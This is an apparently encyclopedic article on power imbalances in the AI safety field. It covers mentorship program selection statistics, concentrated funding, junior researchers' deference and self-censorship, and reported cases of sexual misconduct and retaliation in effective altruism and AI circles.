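# Power imbalances between senior AI safety researchers and newcomers

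## How scarce mentors and concentrated funding create power over newcomers

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The field is young and small, and far more people want to join it than its experienced members can train. Most of its charitable money also passes through a few funders. Senior researchers, meaning those established enough to mentor, hire, recommend or advise funders, therefore have considerable power over junior researchers, meaning those who are trying to enter the field or are in their first years in it. Much of this is gatekeeping power, the ability to decide or strongly influence whether someone gets a place in a program, a job, a grant or an introduction. One large program publishes detailed admissions data, but the rest of the evidence is mostly interviews, personal accounts and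 forum discussion.

### The way in

A junior researcher usually starts in a mentorship program, which pairs newcomers with senior researchers on a project for a fixed term. The next step is funding to continue the work, through a program extension or a grant. The researcher may then get a job at a research non-profit, a government institute or the safety team of an AI company.

The best documented of these programs is MATS, which has offices in Berkeley and London and whose name once stood for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows (called "scholars" in earlier cohorts) work full-time for ten to twelve weeks, meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, and can then apply for six to twelve more months of funded research. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field. Fellows who work under the program's Anthropic mentors frequently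 get funding and further mentorship afterwards, and often go on to work at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. The senior researcher who supervises a fellow's first project may therefore also evaluate the fellow for the extension and have a say in their first job.

Newcomers can also enter the field through other programs. SPAR, a remote program that allows part-time work, took about 300 people in one round in 2025, roughly three times as many as MATS, though it pays no stipend. One estimate from spring 2026 was that between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish a research fellowship in the field that year. Many of those fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

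### Where influence comes from

Senior people's power comes only partly from their job titles. In 2022, Julia Wise, a community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism, listed sources of power in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reason. EA's funders and social networks overlap with those of AI safety.

Grantmakers and major donors have power through funding, as does anyone whose opinion grantmakers listen to. Staff and board members can affect hiring and promotion in their organisation, even for people they don't manage. Others have influence because they choose whom to introduce to whom, or because they control access to events, retreats, offices and parties. Wise's impression is that people under about 25 give others' opinions more weight and find it harder to say when they are uncomfortable. Someone a beginner once looked up to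 may keep some influence over them after the two have become peers. Demographic and cultural differences also contribute to power imbalances, including differences in race, gender, accent, shared background knowledge, and whether people grew up in places where authority is seldom questioned.

On this account, seniority depends on the setting. One person may have more influence through a job and another through reputation, and Wise knew of two people who had each hired the other. Two colleagues who start as equals can end up with one managing the other. Wise also observed that people who ask a community member for a favour don't feel they are pulling rank, although the other person may agree even if the favour is more of a burden than the asker intended. These observations come from one experienced caseworker, and nobody has measured how much each source of power matters in AI safety.

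### The gates at MATS

Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explain in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that MATS chooses its mentors first, and staff then select scholars to each mentor's specification. Their main reason is that mentors can best judge who will contribute to their projects. They also give a financial reason. The number of scholars MATS can support depends on its funding, which depends partly on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors. Funders therefore have some influence over a cohort before any junior researcher has applied.

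People who want to mentor at MATS also compete for places. For Winter 2024-25, the program heard from 87 would-be mentors, who wanted 223 scholars in total, when it expected to take 80. Senior advisers rated the candidates, and 38 became mentors. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to mentor the next cohort and 57 did so. At MATS, at least, more people are willing to mentor than the program has places for, which complicates the claim that mentors are scarce. Mentors whom advisers and funders rate highly are scarce, and at times money is too. In Winter 2023-24, the program could not afford all the scholars its chosen mentors wanted.

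The second selection step applies to applicants. In Winter 2023-24, 429 people applied and 15% got into the main research phase. Acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor. Mentors wrote their own questions and tasks, some demanding. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on an open research problem. Nanda then took 30 people into a month of remote training and kept 10.

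Those figures are now history. By the program's own account in a forum discussion, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in Summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in Summer 2025. The 4.3% counts everybody who entered the first stage; among people who completed every stage the rate was about 7%. The Summer 2026 cohort was the largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. It was also the first in which staff reviewed applications centrally. Until then each "stream", a group of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, had reviewed its own. The table follows the counts in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

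| Stage, Summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | Screening by a language model |
| Reached the mentors' streams | 804 | 36.5% | Mainly scores from a language model using set criteria |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | Mentors' review |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | Mentors' review |
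| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | Position in mentors' rankings |

The 5.7% can't be compared directly with the earlier rate for Summer 2025, because the two use different denominators. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,454 completed applications for Summer 2025, so that cohort's 98 fellows represent a rate of 6.7%. On that basis, entry became slightly harder rather than easier, though the new process may also have changed what counts as a completed application.

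Central reviewers rejected 1,399 applicants, and mentors then left 615 of the remaining 804 unranked. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, a matching procedure combines mentors' rankings of applicants with applicants' rankings of streams. This gives applicants some say over where they go, but they still cannot get in unless a mentor wants them.

Connections help somewhat at this stage. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants in 2026 who named a referee from an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of everyone else. Much of the gap may be due to the applicants rather than their references, since people with such referees have often already done relevant work. Among applicants for empirical research who had reached the mentors, having a safety referee predicted ranking only a little better than chance (an AUC of 0.57,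 where 0.5 is chance).

Scholars go through a third selection when they apply for the extension. In Winter 2023-24, MATS leaders chose among applicants based on mentor endorsements, grades for a written research plan, and whether the scholar had secured outside funding. That funding typically came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker with roots in EA, or from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Fifty scholars applied and 36 got in. Of the 42 who asked the Long-Term Future Fund for money, 30 received it.

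MATS has since dropped the need to find an outside funder. MATS's *Summer 2022*, which also gives the terms for autumn 2026 despite its title, lists the mentor's evaluation and the program's review of the proposed research as the two grounds for acceptance. About 80% of applicants get in. Each month, the program arranges $7,680 for stipend and housing and $8,000 for computing, or roughly $94,000 over the default six months. Fellows are surely better off without a separate funding application, but fewer opinions now go into the decision, and the mentor's probably counts for more.

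MATS (2026) analysed several cohorts and found that mentors' scores for separate qualities mostly moved together, with a single factor accounting for 60% to 70% of the variation. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of a fellow influences every specific score. If so, a fellow who makes a poor overall impression on their mentor may get little credit for particular strengths.

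### What employers look for

References matter most when newcomers apply for jobs. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field. Technical organisations described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so employers look for candidates who need little supervision, and they try hard to avoid hiring mistakes. Interviewees gave the most weight to having worked directly with the candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who had, and less to credentials, interviews or publications. They found ordinary academic letters of little use because, they said, every professor calls their students brilliant.

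Data from the program itself suggest why employers behave this way. Information in the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. If applications predict performance this poorly, an employer has good reason to ask someone who watched the applicant work. In AI safety that person is often a single mentor who supervised one project of about three months. Some interviewees thought three months was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision, and some wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation.

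The study has limits, some of which MATS acknowledges. It synthesises impressions from organisations that MATS picked, and relatively few of the interviews were about governance work. MATS also runs a fellowship, so it benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are crucial to hiring. Still, the finding about references is what one would expect in a small field where supervision takes a lot of time. Nobody has measured how much a lukewarm or missing reference hurts a candidate's chances.

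The employers interviewed also expected demand for junior technical roles to fall within two to five years. They said experienced engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than inexperienced ones, who tend to accept poor output uncritically.

### Few grantmakers, one very large funder

A junior researcher without a job or an extension can look for a grant, but very few people decide on such grants. An insider estimated in 2026 that there are 30 to 60 of them worldwide, who together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Well over half of the philanthropic money probably comes from Coefficient Giving, which has also funded MATS. That share is also an informed guess, because part of Coefficient's AI safety grantmaking is not public. Its total giving across all causes was around $1 billion in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

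Counting funders can make the field look more diverse than it is. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated in November, warns that some money may appear in its tables twice, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot, a training organisation that also makes grants. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that in global health, the charity evaluator GiveWell is a poor counterweight to Coefficient because Coefficient has passed it about $1 billion. On this view, concentration depends on the size of funders as well as their number. Regranting adds a second person's judgement, which has some value for an applicant the main funder has turned down, but it doesn't help much if the main funder stops paying the regranter.

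Smaller alternatives look fragile. The earlier bulletin describes one fund that started with $10 million in 2023 and now seems to be spending the last of its money, and another that was looking for new leadership in April 2026.

Funding for AI safety is likely to grow. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reproduces a forecast of rising donations from AI companies and their employees. It also says that staff capacity already limits how much Coefficient and other major funders give, and that a single new grantmaker could direct tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. New donors with their own staff would spread power among more people. But if the money grows faster than the number of people who allocate it, each of them will have more discretion, less time per applicant, and more reason to rely on the word of researchers they already trust.

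### Why weak outside options create dependence

How much this matters to a person depends on their outside option, the best alternative they have if a working relationship ends. MATS asked its Winter 2023-24 scholars what they would most likely have done without the program. Only 13% said they would have been doing alignment research with a mentor, while 24% would have done it without one and 21% would have worked at a technology company outside the field. Many of the scholars were plainly employable but lacked another way to do this kind of work under supervision.

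As an illustration, suppose a junior researcher who needs to apply again applies to five programs, each of which accepts 4.3% of applicants and decides independently of the others. The chance of at least one offer is 1 − (1 − 0.043)⁵, or about 20%. If losing a senior researcher's reference lowered the chance at each program to 1%, the chance of at least one offer would fall to 1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵, or about 5%.

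The 1% is an assumption and may be too low. If each chance fell only in proportion to the gap between MATS applicants with and without a safety referee (19.6% and 7.2%), the total chance would be about 8%, and even that assumes the reference causes the whole gap. Assuming independence, on the other hand, makes the total too high. Programs read much the same CV and may hear from the same referees; applicants to Astra, another Berkeley fellowship, can reuse the references they gave to MATS. If all five programs made the same decision about every applicant, applying to five would give no better chance of acceptance than applying to one.

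On the original numbers, though, three quarters of the applicant's chances depend on one mentor's goodwill. The applicant roughly knows this and will think twice before doing anything that might damage the relationship, even if the mentor makes no threats and is unaware of having this power. If the relationship ends, the mentor loses some help on a project, and in Summer 2026 there were more than six people in the mentors' pool for every offer.

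Savings, a doctoral place or a job to go back to all reduce this dependence, but joining a program can mean losing them. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a first-person account by an applicant who had a place on a master's course in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Eight of the nine MATS streams they tried rejected them, as did Astra and OpenAI's safety fellowship. The ninth stream, at OpenAI, made an offer and wanted an answer within a few days, and the applicant dropped out of the master's course to accept. The account is happy and recommends the program warmly, but the applicant entered the fellowship with a weaker fallback than they had before the offer.

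### The case for letting mentors choose

There is a serious defence of giving mentors this much control over selection. They know their own projects and can tell who is likely to contribute. Their time is the limiting resource, and mentoring takes some of it from research that the field also wants. In the Winter 2023-24 survey, 74% of mentors who responded said mentoring took time from projects they pursued outside MATS, and 95% said an additional scholar would have slowed their own work. Rocket and colleagues conclude that the program should risk rejecting a strong applicant rather than risk admitting a weak one. Mentors who had to take people they did not choose might well stop mentoring, which would leave newcomers worse off.

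This seems right, but there is little evidence that mentors choose well. Over three cohorts, applicants with higher scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, the scores had no relation to mentors' later ratings. Most people with low scores never got in, which could hide a real relationship. Average ratings also stayed about the same when MATS moved part of the review to central staff, so mentors may not need to control every stage to get people they are satisfied with.

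The defence also justifies only part of the control mentors have. It explains why a mentor should decide who joins a project, but not why the same mentor's opinion should weigh so heavily later, when the fellow needs an extension, a grant or a job. Mentors know the fellow's work best by then, and any sensible process would ask them. But a mentor can be mistaken, or can have fallen out with the fellow for reasons unrelated to research, and the scarcity of mentors' time is no reason to rely on the mentor's opinion alone.

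## How dependence affects what junior researchers say and work on

A junior researcher who needs a mentor's good opinion has reasons to agree with the mentor even when unconvinced. But agreement is often sensible, since the mentor usually knows more. This makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a junior researcher accepts a plan out of fear or because they have learned something.

### Three reasons for agreeing

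Suppose a fellow reports at a weekly meeting that a simple method detects lying in a language model with surprisingly high accuracy, and their mentor says the result is probably a bug. The fellow agrees and spends the week checking whether test examples leaked into the training data. This is reasonable trust in expertise, because the mentor has seen many such results turn out to be wrong (one researcher's rule of thumb is an 80% chance of a bug), and the fellow will return to their original view if the checks find no problem.

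Now suppose the result survives, and the mentor wants to publish it with a comparison against one weak baseline. The fellow suspects that a better baseline would erase most of the gain. But the mentor will evaluate them for the extension in two weeks, and the fellow fears a bad evaluation, so they say the plan sounds good. The fellow's opinion hasn't changed, and they would probably share it freely with a friend in another stream.

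Junior researchers can imitate work that gets rewarded even if they neither trust nor fear their mentors. For example, when a mentor asks for project ideas, a new fellow might propose another lie-detection study without being told to, because last year's fellow got a job at an AI company with one. A few months later, the new fellow may sincerely believe that lie detection is the most important problem in the field, having had little reason to examine the alternatives.

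Deference means adopting or voicing a senior person's view because of who holds it, rather than because one has checked the reasons. A fellow who trusts a mentor about a bug is deferring, and so is one who pretends to like a baseline. Imitation may involve no particular senior person, and it is harder to detect. An anonymous survey could reveal a hidden objection to the baseline, but a fellow who has come to favor lie detection through imitation would report no disagreement.

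### What juniors hold back

According to Julia Wise, juniors' stated opinions drift towards those of seniors because juniors shape what they say to fit what they think the senior person believes or wants to hear. They may not notice they are doing it. The senior person hears agreement and can't tell how much of it is real.

Social occasions add to the pressure. Wise writes that juniors who share a space with senior people often feel that the seniors are sizing them up as future hires or grantees, and that they are often right, so every lunch feels a bit like a job interview. One reader who had recently started working full-time on an EA project replied that more than half the people at some social events had a professional stake in the reader's work. Other juniors don't realise that anyone is forming an impression of them. Wise thinks casual time and conversation about things other than work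 may help juniors who feel anxious, and that those who are unaware may benefit from a warning.

Geographic concentration makes it riskier for junior AI safety researchers to voice doubts. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer (whose main funder is Coefficient Giving), describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same handful of buildings in a few cities. If a junior researcher questions somebody's research agenda at a party, a future employer can easily hear about it.

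Most of Wise's advice is for the senior person, who should ask for the junior's thoughts before giving their own, leave time for half-formed ideas and offer some of their own. When a junior disagrees, the senior person should show appreciation and later point out anything that changed as a result. Wise also suggests volunteering valid criticisms of one's own work and stating cruxes, the considerations that a conclusion depends on. A mentor might say that a plan makes sense only if the method will work on larger models, and that they wouldn't expect agreement from anyone who doubts this. The junior researcher can then object to that assumption without seeming to reject the mentor's judgement as a whole.

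Asking fellows for their answers before they hear their mentor's can make a group more accurate. If a mentor is right about 75% of yes-or-no research questions and each of five fellows is right about 65%, with everyone's errors independent, a fellow who must act alone does best to follow the mentor. But the group can do better if the fellows answer first and it follows the mentor unless at least four of them disagree. The fellows then leave the mentor's answer unchanged 94.6% of the time when it is right and correct it 42.8% of the time when it is wrong. The group is right in 0.75 × 0.946 + 0.25 × 0.428, or about 82%, of cases, compared with 75% if the fellows merely repeat the mentor's answer. The true gain would be smaller because real fellows read the same papers and share some mistakes. Still, a fellow can sensibly act on the mentor's view while saying what they would have concluded alone.

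Wise's steps can't do much to ease junior researchers' fear of speaking up when the person inviting criticism also writes their references. Wise has often passed on feedback anonymously for people who worried about future jobs or funding.

Nobody has yet shown how often junior AI safety researchers hold back. The evidence is mainly Wise's experience and statements by people who say they or others have done it. For instance, one group of anonymous critics of EA wrote that many people probably agreed with them but had kept quiet to protect their careers and funding. To get better data, James-Hartree (2026) published *"Prestige Tax"* in April, inviting people with less than five years' experience at safety organisations to take a four-minute anonymous survey about what they withhold and why. James-Hartree does not appear to have published any results.

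According to James-Hartree's post, a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin found that 85% of employees had kept important information from supervisors, and later work by Edmondson and colleagues found that new hires become less willing to speak up within their first year. These findings from other workplaces make silence in AI safety likely, but they don't show how common it is. The survey may not measure this reliably either, because its invitation announces the hypothesis, which will tend to attract people who have kept quiet, and because James-Hartree's organisation, the Institute for Classical Dialogue, develops interventions for the problem.

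### Centralised power and shared responsibility

Linsefors (2023), in *Linda Linsefors's Quick takes*, puts more weight on structure than Wise, whose advice assumes that considerate people can reduce the problem. Linsefors argues that centralised power naturally leads to what people see in EA, whoever holds that power, and that the movement should avoid concentrating power until it learns to handle it. A handful of community organisers had told Linsefors privately that they found the Centre for Effective Altruism incompetent or unprofessional, but they had not said so openly because the Centre was their only source of funding.

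Linsefors also holds ordinary members partly responsible, arguing that central organisations get most of their power from other people's trust and aren't at fault if too many people defer to them too much. Linsefors therefore thinks members should give the word of high-status people no more weight than anyone else's, and small donors should decide for themselves where to give instead of using EA's central funds. Linsefors doesn't rule out that particular people are also to blame.

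The point about responsibility seems fair for people who trust or imitate too readily, but it doesn't fit the organisers in Linsefors's own example well, since they had already made up their minds and still felt unable to speak. People also disagree about how centralised the movement is. *Decision making and decentralisation in EA* describes it as in the middle on decision-making power and culture, and very decentralised on ownership. It also says that many people think EA is more centralised than it is, and may leave gaps unfilled because they expect central groups to deal with them. Both descriptions could be true, because a movement with many independent organisations can still look like a single funder to someone who lives on one grant.

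### What juniors choose to work on

The choice of a research topic can affect someone's whole career, while silence may last only as long as a project. Mentors mostly choose people for projects they already have in mind, so yams, a commenter on the EA Forum, calls it naive to assume that applicants can be put in a single ranking from best to worst. Someone whose interests don't match any mentor's agenda has to adopt one of those agendas or stay out. One prospective applicant, new to AI and without technical skills, wanted a mentor who would let them think, write and face challenges until they had a thesis worth pursuing. Most mentors seemed to want to test specific hypotheses, and the person was unsure about applying at all.

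Junior researchers who get into a program like MATS have little time, and a question that might take two years to produce results is a poor choice for someone who will soon need an extension. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, the extension itself should help scholars produce "legible, high-quality output", meaning work that outsiders can readily judge. Scholars have good reason to want this, since over 60% of one MATS cohort named their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the program. MATS has also tried many times to run workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy, but engagement was low. One observer suspected that fellows competing for extension funding won't make time for them.

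Funders and employers also influence which topics researchers choose. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who attributes the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out how neural networks compute their outputs) to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. One critic estimated that between a third and a half of the projects in an early 2024 cohort of the MATS program were on this subject. The critic worried that strong engineers who lacked the skills to judge its usefulness were taking it up because particular senior researchers vouched for it. MATS then moved away from the subject, which improved the critic's opinion of the program.

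The same thing can happen inside companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that the company's publication review affected which projects people were willing to take on, because they didn't want to spend a lot of time on work they might not be able to publish. This is one person's account of one company, but it is plausible that a review process could have this effect even if nobody forbade a topic.

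Rewards may also draw people into research who would do more good elsewhere. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argues that researchers get more status, more pay and better access to offices and advisers than people who start organisations or train others. Kidd, a founder in the field, acknowledges a conflict of interest. A 2025 count of more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships supports part of the argument, as the person counting knew of only three for people who did not want to be researchers.

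The imbalance has a partial defence. Someone with long experience of hiring replied to that count that they could train a technical person to manage people, but could not teach a business graduate enough technical understanding to set priorities. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* thought founding an organisation already carried fairly high status, and generally advised against it until a person had experience in the field, because founders face very hard judgements and have no mentor to defer to.

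### The dispute over what MATS selects for

Kidd's post led to an argument in late 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. Kidd had written in a reply that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, answered that the median participant had obviously been getting worse for several cohorts. Habryka said that half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of a program. Habryka thought recent participants might be better at machine learning but were worse contributors to the field.

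Kidd disputed the "half" and pointed to improvements in mentors' ratings, job placements and CodeSignal scores. Habryka suggested that ratings were rising because MATS now had more mentors who wanted almost only machine-learning skill. Kidd called this basically correct, since more and more mentors care mainly about how well someone carries out research, and considered it a feature of the program. The two agree on much of what happened but disagree about whether mentors' present needs are a good guide to what the field needs. Habryka worries that organisations hiring machine-learning researchers have the most money, and that a program serving them will neglect people who could set direction.

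The available figures don't settle this. Higher CodeSignal scores are weak evidence of better researchers, since they didn't predict mentors' ratings of admitted scholars. Nobody appears to have tested participants' understanding of AI risk. Someone who attended two cohorts called Habryka's claim "sadly somewhat true", but thought most people in the later cohort were very concerned about the risk. They guessed that quality had gone down slightly, although the earlier cohort had also contained more people who were very incompetent.

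A MATS mentor in the thread focused on incentives, saying that legible projects do the most for scholars' careers even when mentors want them to spend their time thinking carefully. The mentor thought most of the projects at a recent poster session looked shallow, but acknowledged that deep work is hard to complete in three months. The mentor had spent a 2017 internship mostly thinking about AI safety, producing some blog posts, and believed it had helped. For the latest cohort, the mentor therefore selected people who seemed happy to do the same. It is not known whether this worked, and those scholars will still compete for jobs with others who have papers.

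Another critic complained that MATS had removed nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. Kidd replied that this referred to two people, and that the decision drew on an expert selection committee and feedback from past scholars. The critic confirmed this and praised how well MATS is run, but said deferring to committees does not excuse poor research priorities. Kidd's reply also shows that scholars have some influence over mentors, at least collectively. But if scholars rate mentors partly by how much work they can show afterwards, their feedback will push mentors towards legible projects as well.

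### How much deference is reasonable

Juniors still have good reason to defer to senior researchers on some questions. Kidd has argued elsewhere that training a researcher takes a long time, that many drop out, and that it often requires apprenticeship because mentors pass on knowledge that is hard to write down. This includes which results to distrust, when a baseline is too weak, and whether a failing idea deserves another attempt. Beginners could learn all this from their own mistakes, but an hour with someone who has already made them may save months. Some of it can also be learned by reading. Several mentors have said that newcomers read too little, and one had learned a great deal from reading everything on a single researcher's blog.

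Early deference may also make people more original later. The thinking behind MATS's design is that if newcomers don't absorb what experts already understand, the field will fill with naive, overconfident opinions, and novices exploring will repeat the same basic mistakes. A scholar can provisionally adopt a mentor's picture of the problem, work within it for a few months, and then be much better able to see where it is wrong.

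Scholars eventually need to learn to question their mentors' view of the field. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, addressed to the program now called MATS, argued that independent alignment researchers need to be exceptionally good at philosophy of science, partly because the field has no settled paradigm. Without one, a mentor's choice of problem is closer to a bet than to established knowledge.

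On the EA Forum, a doctoral student in AI safety criticized deference but defended apprenticeship. The student said that experience, or training under someone experienced, is critically important for success and that EA undervalues it. The student objected to a small community certifying its own experts. In the student's account, researchers read a blog post and decide its claim is worth looking into. Others notice their interest and assume the claim is plausible, and soon people are building on it although nobody has defended it rigorously. Each person's trust may be reasonable, but the resulting consensus has had little checking.

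The student's remedy was peer review at established academic venues. This would also give junior researchers a judgement that doesn't come from their mentor. But it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, as long as a whole MATS program. Peer review also rewards output that others can easily assess, so it wouldn't help the scholar who wants to sit and think.

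Deferring to a mentor is probably easiest to justify on questions of method, where the mentor has a record that others can inspect. Deference is harder to justify when the question is which problems matter most. Senior people like Habryka and Kidd disagree about that, so a junior researcher who wants to defer still has to choose whom to defer to.

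## Misconduct across differences in power and the cost of reporting it

A junior researcher who depends on a mentor may hesitate to question the mentor's choice of baseline or turn down the mentor's invitation to dinner. That dependence can also make it risky to complain about mistreatment. Most of the public evidence comes from EA and the AI scene in the San Francisco Bay Area. None of the cases below is clearly a complaint by a fellow about their assigned mentor, so they bear on mentorship programs only indirectly.

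### How an advance becomes hard to refuse

Suppose a mentor asks a fellow out to dinner in the second week of a program, and the fellow isn't sure whether it is a date. Dinner takes only an evening and refusing might lose some goodwill, so the fellow goes and is friendly. The mentor takes this for interest and suggests a second dinner, which is harder to refuse because the fellow would now have to explain a change of mind. When the mentor finally admits to being attracted, the evaluation for the fellow's extension is a month away, and the fellow may refuse too gently for the mentor to recognize it as a refusal.

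Complaining is harder still when work, housing and friendship overlap. The mentor may be close to the fellow's housemates, and witnesses may want a job from the same mentor. A complaint then puts the fellow's room and friendships at risk, along with the mentor's reference.

Boundaries can be hard to set even when nobody has a romantic motive. Julia Wise describes a senior EA member who hugged people freely at work, and realised only after a long time that a junior colleague probably disliked it but hadn't felt able to say so.

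Senior people can badly misread such situations. In *A statement and an apology*, Cotton-Barratt (2023) describes a friendship with a woman he met through EA when he was a researcher, older than her and more central in the movement. He remembered conversations in which, as he understood them, they had explicitly said they were attracted to each other. When he checked a draft of the apology with her, he learned that this had not been her experience. He had known that employers and grantmakers must be careful, but had barely noticed the power his age and standing gave him. He had also assumed that anyone uncomfortable would tell him, and now thinks it unfair to expect that of the person with less power.

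### Relationships across power levels

Wise doesn't tell people in EA to stop dating each other. Many of them appreciate having a partner who shares their values, understands their work and can offer advice and introductions.

A common worry is favouritism, where the junior partner gets opportunities that should have gone to someone else. Wise adds that the junior partner can also lose out in several ways. A senior partner anxious to be fair may treat them worse than a stranger. The junior partner may avoid applying for jobs or grants in which the senior one has a say, or a conflict-of-interest policy may rule them out. Colleagues may credit their successes to the relationship. Even someone who entered the relationship freely may find it harder to set limits or leave.

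The senior partner takes risks too. Other people may think they have behaved unethically, whether or not they have, and may blame them more if the relationship ends badly. Handling a conflict of interest poorly can also damage their career.

These problems are worse in a field with few funders. Wise once advised two people considering a relationship. One worked at a main source of funding in the area where the other hoped to work. The funder's policy required the senior person to withdraw from any decision about the junior one, and Wise offered to help the junior person find other funders. Even then, the remaining decision-makers would be judging a colleague's partner. In polyamorous relationships the conflict can involve more people, and some have said they don't feel comfortable applying to their partner's partner for funding.

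Wise advises couples to discuss early on what they will do if one of them applies to the other's organisation, to move slowly, and to ask a trusted person to watch for problems. People who run organisations or grant programs might decide not to start relationships within the movement. Wise also warns people not to rely entirely on their own confidence that they will handle a relationship well. This advice is sensible, but it will only restrain people who care about behaving decently.

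### The allegations in TIME and Bloomberg

In February 2023, TIME published allegations from seven women connected to EA of misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people and corroborated the women's accounts through others involved, people the women had spoken to shortly afterwards, and documents from the time. The accounts are therefore considerably stronger than rumours, but they remain allegations, and one accused man denied them in an interview. Many of the women asked for anonymity, citing the small number of people and organisations that control desirable jobs.

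At least one account concerns AI research directly. Sonia Joseph, who spoke on the record, was 22 and starting a career in AI when she had dinner with a prominent man in the field who was nearly twice her age. She told TIME that he recommended "pedophilic relationships" between older men and very young women as a way to transfer knowledge, and that she felt he was grooming her. Her roommate confirmed that Joseph had told her about it. The article describes an introduction and a dinner but mentions no mentorship.

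Speaking publicly also carried risks. In November 2022, Keerthana Gopalakrishnan wrote on the EA Forum that the culture of the effective altruism movement was hostile to women. One commenter called the post bigoted towards polyamorous people, another thought it did more harm than good, and she took it down.

In March 2023, Bloomberg reported on interviews with eight women from EA, AI safety and the rationalist community, a social scene devoted to clear reasoning that overlaps with both. Five of them alleged sexual assault or misconduct. One said that a prominent AI researcher had sexually abused her, and that after she confronted him she lost job offers, speaking slots and invitations to AI events. She also said people told her that such allegations held back AI safety. Such retaliation is hard to prove because organisers don't have to give a reason for dropping a speaker.

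In another case Bloomberg described, two people in 2018 accused a man who had worked for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, of abusing them while they were in relationships with him. They had been 19 and he was about twice their age. A committee at the Center circulated a summary of its investigation into earlier claims, which largely cleared him and called him an ally who was aligned with the Center's strategy. After an outcry, the Center called its response "terribly inadequate", disbanded the committee and banned him from its events. The Center was admitting that it had handled the matter badly, which does not by itself establish what he did. If a committee considers how useful the accused is to the mission, people have good reason not to report useful colleagues.

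Some readers objected that Bloomberg's cases were years old and that the article left out how the community had dealt with them. Others replied that journalists probably find only a small share of the people affected.

### An admission and a formal finding

One woman told TIME that an influential figure in EA had arranged for her to fly to the UK for a job interview. She said she was surprised that she was expected to stay at his home, and that he told her he had needed to masturbate before seeing her. On 20 February 2023, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he was the man. He had resigned nine days earlier from the board of EV UK, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

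Cotton-Barratt gave context that the article lacked. He said that the act took place before she arrived, and that he told her about it afterwards, when they were friends who had both talked openly about sex. He also said that he had suggested her as a candidate but had no part in the employer's decision. He still considered his behaviour a serious mistake, and admitted to expressing attraction to someone in a way he regretted on four other occasions. This case concerns EA in general. He did mentor researchers, but he describes this relationship as a friendship with some professional contact.

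The woman had reported him to Wise in 2021, several years after the events. In the discussion of a statement by the other board members (Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues), Wise said she had spoken to him and some of his colleagues. Researchers he mentored also received an email inviting them to raise concerns. He apologised, and the woman told Wise she felt relieved. Wise's advice on power drew partly on this case. Yet he stayed on the board, and most of its members learned of the complaint only after TIME's article appeared.

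The boards of EV US and EV UK commissioned an investigation led by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills and published their conclusions in 2024. They unanimously found that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women younger and less influential than he was, and that the differences in power were sometimes formal. In at least one case, he kept trying to make contact after being asked to stop. The boards called this sexual misconduct and banned him from their activities for two years from his resignation. They also found that CEA's community health team had made important mistakes, partly because Wise was his friend and had no formal way to hand the case over.

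Cotton-Barratt said the finding about unwanted contact confused him, but accepted the overall impression as broadly accurate. Two charities, not a court, made the findings, and only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report.

### One researcher's account of retaliation

An AI researcher in her twenties has written a much longer first-person account under the pseudonym Lucretia. She also spoke to TIME, so her post doesn't independently corroborate its article. She thinks "woman in AI" describes her experience better than "woman in EA". The man she accuses, whom she also gives a pseudonym, was an AI safety researcher. Nothing in the account suggests he was her assigned mentor.

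She arrived in Silicon Valley with less than $500 and stayed at his house because she knew almost nobody else there. She alleges emotional and sexual abuse, and says she kept quiet partly because she feared he would discredit her with influential researchers. She began to speak up months after getting away from him, once she had raised money for her own company. This fits the point that people complain more easily when they have a good outside option, although she also says she needed time to understand what had happened.

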